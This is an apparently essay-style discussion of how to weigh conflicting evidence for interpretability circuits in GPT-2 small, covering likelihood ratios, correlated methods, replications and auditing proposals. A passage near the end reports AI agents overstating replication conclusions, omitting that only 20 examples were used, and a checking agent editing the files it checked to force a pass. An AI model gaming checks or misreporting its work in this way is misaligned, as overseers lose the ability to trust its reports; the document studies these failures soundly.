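When weights, ablation and patching point to different circuits in GPT-2 small, it's tempting either to dismiss the circuit or to explain the difference away. A better response is to treat each result as evidence, and to ask how likely it would be if the claim were true and how likely if the claim were false. The ratio of these two probabilities, called the likelihood ratio, determines how much the result should change a researcher's confidence:

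$$\frac{p_{\text{after}}}{1-p_{\text{after}}} = \frac{p_{\text{before}}}{1-p_{\text{before}}} \times \frac{P(\text{result}\mid\text{true})}{P(\text{result}\mid\text{false})}$$

### An illustrative calculation

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a researcher gives a probability of 0.30 to the claim that a certain head helps GPT-2 small solve IOI. Patching the head then changes the output, a result four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The odds rise from 0.43 to 1.71, a probability of 0.63. The table shows the effect of one further result.

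| Further result | Likelihood ratio | Probability of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.63 |
| Independent support of equal strength | 4 | 0.87 |
| Support from a method with the same prompts and output measure | 1.3 | 0.69 |
| Contrary result | 0.4 | 0.41 |

Agreement from a similar method adds little confidence because an error in the first method's result will probably appear in the other's too. If the similar method would agree 95% of the time when the claim is true and 73% of the time when it is false, agreement is only 1.3 times as likely when the claim is true. Five such results would add less confidence than one independent result.

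The contrary result leaves the claim at 0.41, still above the starting point of 0.30. A contrary result should count for less when the method often misses real effects. A method that detects only 20% of real connections and wrongly flags 5% of the others has a ratio of 4 when it finds a connection (20/5), but 0.84 when it doesn't (80/95). Its failure to find a connection should therefore barely change confidence that the connection exists.

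Nobody can measure these likelihood ratios directly in GPT-2 small, because its true circuits are unknown, but models with known circuits allow a rough estimate. The median scores that Tan and colleagues report for ACDC imply a ratio of about 40 for an edge that ACDC keeps and about 0.45 for one that it rejects. Only about 6% of the edges in those models belong to the circuit, so a ratio of 40 raises the probability that a kept edge belongs to it to only 0.7. Both ratios are probably closer to 1 in GPT-2 small, where backup heads make the search harder.

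### Methods that make the same mistakes

ACDC and EAP are far from independent. They usually compare the same clean and corrupted prompts using the same output measure, and EAP estimates the kind of effect that ACDC measures directly. If the corrupted prompts don't change a name's position, both methods will miss heads that carry only information about position. Agreement between the two mainly shows that EAP's approximation worked.

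*Position* (Lin and Liu, 2026) lists three assumptions behind activation patching. The patched components must account for every causal pathway, patching must not activate dormant parallel circuits, and the output measure must reflect the property of interest. Many patching studies can agree without testing these assumptions, and the backup name movers suggest that the assumption about dormant circuits fails for IOI. Lin and Liu audited ten papers, including the original IOI and ACDC studies, and found that none had a section stating such assumptions. They report the same for a further sample of 30 papers, but their coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, which were unlikely to reveal such a section.

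An analysis of weights can also depend on earlier patching. Merullo and colleagues began their search with a head from the published IOI circuit, and Cao and colleagues used that circuit to decide which heads to examine. Their results are useful evidence about how those heads work, because the tests could have failed, but much less evidence that those are the right heads.

Tracing methods are closer to independent. Franco and Crovella avoid corrupted prompts, partly because patching can miss alternative pathways and trigger self-repair. But their 2024 study used the 15 templates of the original IOI study, left out the MLP blocks, and traced a head only when it gave more than half its attention to a single token. They also validated their method partly by checking that it recovered known circuits. That overlap can be used as evidence for the method or for the circuit, but using it for both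 counts the same evidence twice.

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) reports high overlap between the circuits found by ACC++ and those found by path patching, ACDC and EAP, as judged against published reference circuits. Because ACC++ needs no corrupted prompts or patching, this agreement should count for more than agreement between ACDC and EAP. It isn't fully independent, since ACC++ also starts from the logits of the answer and runs on the usual IOI templates. For claims about what a head does, the most independent check is to test its weight matrices on the whole vocabulary, as McDougall and colleagues did for head 10.7, because this uses no task prompts.

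### What a disagreement removes

The same contrary result can be serious for one kind of claim and irrelevant to another.

#### Location

The evidence about location is among the strongest for IOI. In one run by Conmy and colleagues, ACDC selected nine heads, all of them in the published 26-head circuit. Nine heads picked at random from the model's 144 would all fall in that circuit about once in 18 million tries. The overlap is therefore not a coincidence, but it could reflect a shared bias, because both studies relied on patching and Arthur Conmy co-wrote both.

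The nine heads ACDC kept were enough to complete the task, and all were previous-token heads, S-inhibition heads or name movers. ACDC left out the other 17, but this is weak evidence against them because ACDC discards components whose work another component can do.

Ablation and path patching seem to disagree about the name movers. Path patching shows that these heads strongly affect the answer, yet removing all three lowers the logit difference by only 5%. The ablation result refutes the claim that the model needs these heads. It is still compatible with the claim that they write the answer in the intact model, because backup heads would compensate for their removal.

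The backup heads need two separate location claims. Ablation supports the claim that the answer depends partly on these heads once the name movers are removed. It doesn't support the claim that they contribute much in normal operation, and none of them is among ACDC's nine heads. Heads 9.0 and 9.7 shouldn't be called backup heads, because no name mover's output reaches them, but they may still affect the answer.

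A list of heads can also look more stable than it is. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained transformers to predict the next step of short logical proofs and compared a dense model with one in which 75% of the weights were zero. The two models' lists of ten important heads overlapped strongly when a fixed rule chose between heads with equal scores, but the overlap fell sharply when the choice was random.

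Suppose 40 heads have the same score in both models, and a rule picks ten of them for each model's list. If the rule always takes the ten lowest-numbered heads, the two lists will be identical. If it picks ten at random for each model, the lists will share two or three heads on average, for a Jaccard index of about 0.14. The perfect agreement under the fixed rule would be no evidence that the models use the same heads.

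#### Wiring

A dispute about one edge usually casts doubt on only that edge, not the rest of the circuit. Sheng and Fu found that the connections in their two models overlapped little, sometimes close to a random baseline, even where the lists of heads overlapped strongly. They compared two models rather than different methods on one model, but their result is a reason not to treat agreement about heads as agreement about connections.

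The connection from previous-token head 4.11 to induction head 5.5 is a good test case because Merullo and colleagues missed it with their weight-based scores, while Chen and colleagues found this type of connection in their traces on almost every prompt.

We can combine the weight-based miss with the successful trace using the invented likelihood ratios. The miss has a ratio of 0.84, which lowers the probability from 0.63 to 0.59. The trace, counted as independent support with a ratio of 4, then raises it to 0.85. The miss lowers the probability only slightly because weight-based scores can easily overlook a real connection. But because the two methods disagree, we can no longer claim that the connection runs through one dominant direction that a researcher can see in the OV matrix.

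#### Role

Evidence about what a head does can change its label without changing its place in the circuit. For example, McDougall and colleagues reinterpreted head 10.7, previously called a "negative name mover", as a head that suppresses copying in general, but its place in the circuit stayed the same.

The name movers have the best-supported role in the IOI circuit because evidence from weights and evidence from activations agree. Their OV matrices copy names, and on real prompts they attend mostly to the correct name. One of them, head 9.6, passes the copying test as a whole, which requires it to rank the specific name near the top. Cao and colleagues' analysis of one sentence seems to conflict with this, because the most important component they found in the head at "Mary" promotes women's names in general. Since the whole head still copies specific names, their result is a reason to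 reject the idea that this one component explains the head, but not to doubt that the head is a name mover.

Methods can also agree on an edge but disagree about what it carries. Path patching, composition scores and ACC++ all support a connection from S-inhibition head 8.6 to name mover 9.9. But in the ACC++ circuits, the query signals reaching 9.9 differ markedly with the order of the names. This makes it unlikely that the S-inhibition heads always send the name movers the same signal, but it gives no reason to doubt the connection.

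#### Uniqueness

Agreement between searches is weak evidence that a circuit is unique. ACDC, for example, might return the same edge every time only because it always tests the edges in the same order. A single counterexample, however, disproves uniqueness. If two subsets of the model perform the task equally well under the same test, neither is unique, no matter how many searches return only one of them.

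Wang and colleagues' smaller, 13-head circuit came closer to the full model's logit difference than the published circuit did, so the claim that no other subset of heads would do as well is false for IOI. This doesn't reduce confidence in the name movers, which are in both circuits. Likewise, Mahale found that results varied between search settings, which is a reason not to report the result of one search as *the* circuit. There could still be a set of heads that matters under most reasonable settings.

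### What replications have found

Researchers who repeat a published study can check for coding errors and chance patterns in the data, which a comparison of methods may miss. In *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) repeated Ortu and colleagues' study of how models choose between a known fact and a false statement in the prompt.

Dotsinski and colleagues first found that GPT-2 small gave the true answer to only 5,179 of the 10,000 prompts when the false statement was absent. Ortu and colleagues had said it did so for every prompt. Dotsinski and colleagues then built a corrected set of 6,098 prompts and reran the experiments.

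The rerun reproduced the main results. Attention blocks again contributed more to the outcome than MLP blocks, and a few late heads had most of the influence. Multiplying by 5 the attention that heads 10.7 and 11.10 gave to the false word raised the share of true answers from 5% to 46%, close to the original increase from 4% to 50%. Rerunning the study was the only way to learn that the data error didn't matter much for the central claim.

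However, the effect was much narrower than it had seemed. When Dotsinski and colleagues divided the original prompts by subject, strengthening the two heads made true answers more common than false ones in only three categories. Two of these, cars and computers, made up more than half of the prompts. Many of those prompts name products such as the "Honda Aviator" and ask for the manufacturer, so the question contains the answer. In the other categories, the model still mostly repeated the false word.

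The wording affected the share of true answers about as much as the heads did. When the experimenters replaced the repeated sentence with a question, that share rose to about half without any intervention.

Dotsinski and colleagues were not involved in the original study, but they used a corrected version of its code, so their replication's methods were not independent. The replication should considerably raise confidence that the reported effect is real on prompts like the original ones. It adds less support for any interpretation of the heads, and it lowers confidence that the effect extends to facts in general.

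#### A replication that claimed too much

Automated research makes it easy to produce replications that appear to support a claim but don't. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, February 2026) presents MechEvalAgent, an AI system that checks interpretability research by running its code as well as reading the report. The paper tests the system on 30 projects: ten attempts by an AI agent to replicate known results, ten open-ended investigations by the same agent, and ten repositories written by people.

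In one replication attempt, on IOI, the agent reported that its circuit "strongly supports" the hypothesis, but the circuit retained −4.2% of the model's logit difference. This means it gave the two names nearly equal logits, with the wrong name slightly higher. MechEvalAgent flagged the contradiction, and a human reviewer also judged the conclusion insufficiently justified.

This failure is very weak evidence against the published IOI circuit. A poor choice of heads or a faulty ablation could produce a score near zero even if the published account is right, and other researchers have measured much higher scores for the published circuit. But anyone who counted replications by their written conclusions would have counted this one in favour. Bai and colleagues suspect that the agent was drawing on its memory of earlier work. If so, its conclusion is not independent of the original paper.

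Another replication attempt had a less obvious fault. The agent was studying how GPT-2 predicts acronyms, and reported a correlation of 0.66 without mentioning that it had used only the first 20 examples. MechEvalAgent obtained a higher correlation, 0.72, on the full dataset.

More than 90% of the 30 projects failed at least one reproducibility check. That figure probably overstates the problem, because a project was counted as failing a check if any one of three automated runs failed it. MechEvalAgent found 67 of the 87 failures that human reviewers identified and another 51 that they missed. However, each project had only one human reviewer, and the reviewers were study authors. In early tests, MechEvalAgent sometimes edited the files it was checking to justify a pass, which led Bai and colleagues to restrict its access.

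### Guidelines, and the risk of rewarding agreement

Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* that the field needs an organised way to check such claims. They propose a public platform where researchers can post replications, criticisms and negative results at any time, and community guidelines developed from these discussions.

Their main example concerns small networks trained on group operations, a generalisation of arithmetic, rather than GPT-2 small. In 2023, Chughtai and colleagues published an explanation of how these networks work, and in 2024 Stander and colleagues published a conflicting one. Both papers passed peer review. Wu and colleagues later concluded that each explanation was partly correct, and that differences in method had made the two hard to compare. Someone who had treated the conflict as proof that one paper was wrong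 would have discarded a partly correct explanation.

Lan and colleagues also point to an easily overlooked result about IOI. In a comment on the forum LessWrong, a researcher reported testing the circuit with causal scrubbing, which replaces activations with values from other inputs that should be equivalent if the explanation is right. The test recovered only a fraction of the logit difference, far less than one would expect from the original faithfulness score. The researcher was unsure how to interpret the numbers, so the result should lower confidence only modestly. A shared record would make it easier to follow up.

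The proposal also includes a tool that records which assumptions and experiments each claim depends on, which would address double counting. If five papers support an edge using the same corrupted prompts, the record would show that they are not five independent results, and a flaw in those prompts would lower confidence in all five.

A fixed protocol could also make the problem worse. If every researcher used the same search, prompts and output measure, their circuits would agree more often, including when they were all wrong. Even good advice, such as preferring the logit difference, can have this effect. In an invented medical example, Lan and colleagues describe auditors who reject a study because its important components have little effect on the logit difference, although they do affect the probability of the answer. For IOI, the logit difference can't detect components that help the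 model predict a name rather than another kind of word, so if researchers always preferred it, they would all miss that part of the mechanism.

Numerical standards for agreement have the same weakness. A circuit could pass the proposed Jaccard threshold of 0.8, or a claim could pass Mahale's filability rule, because all the settings tested shared a bias.

Lan and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They want guidelines to be minimal and open to revision, and warn that passing a checklist can create "a false sense of rigor". In their own demonstration, a language model checked a written explanation of a toy IOI circuit against ten criteria. The explanation passed eight, failing only on repeating the search with different seeds and on exploring ties during pruning. But the model looked for evidence in the text and didn't run any experiments. When Bai and colleagues prevented MechEvalAgent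 from running code, or from seeing it at all, its agreement with human reviewers fell from over 80% to about 45%.

Standardising what researchers disclose would be safer than requiring one method. Sheng and Fu recommend stating which circuit a study reports and how the researchers extracted and compared it. Lin and Liu want authors to test at least one of their assumptions and explain how their conclusions would change if it failed. A shared benchmark run would still help readers compare papers, as long as each study also included a test that doesn't share the benchmark's prompts, output measure or starting hypothesis.
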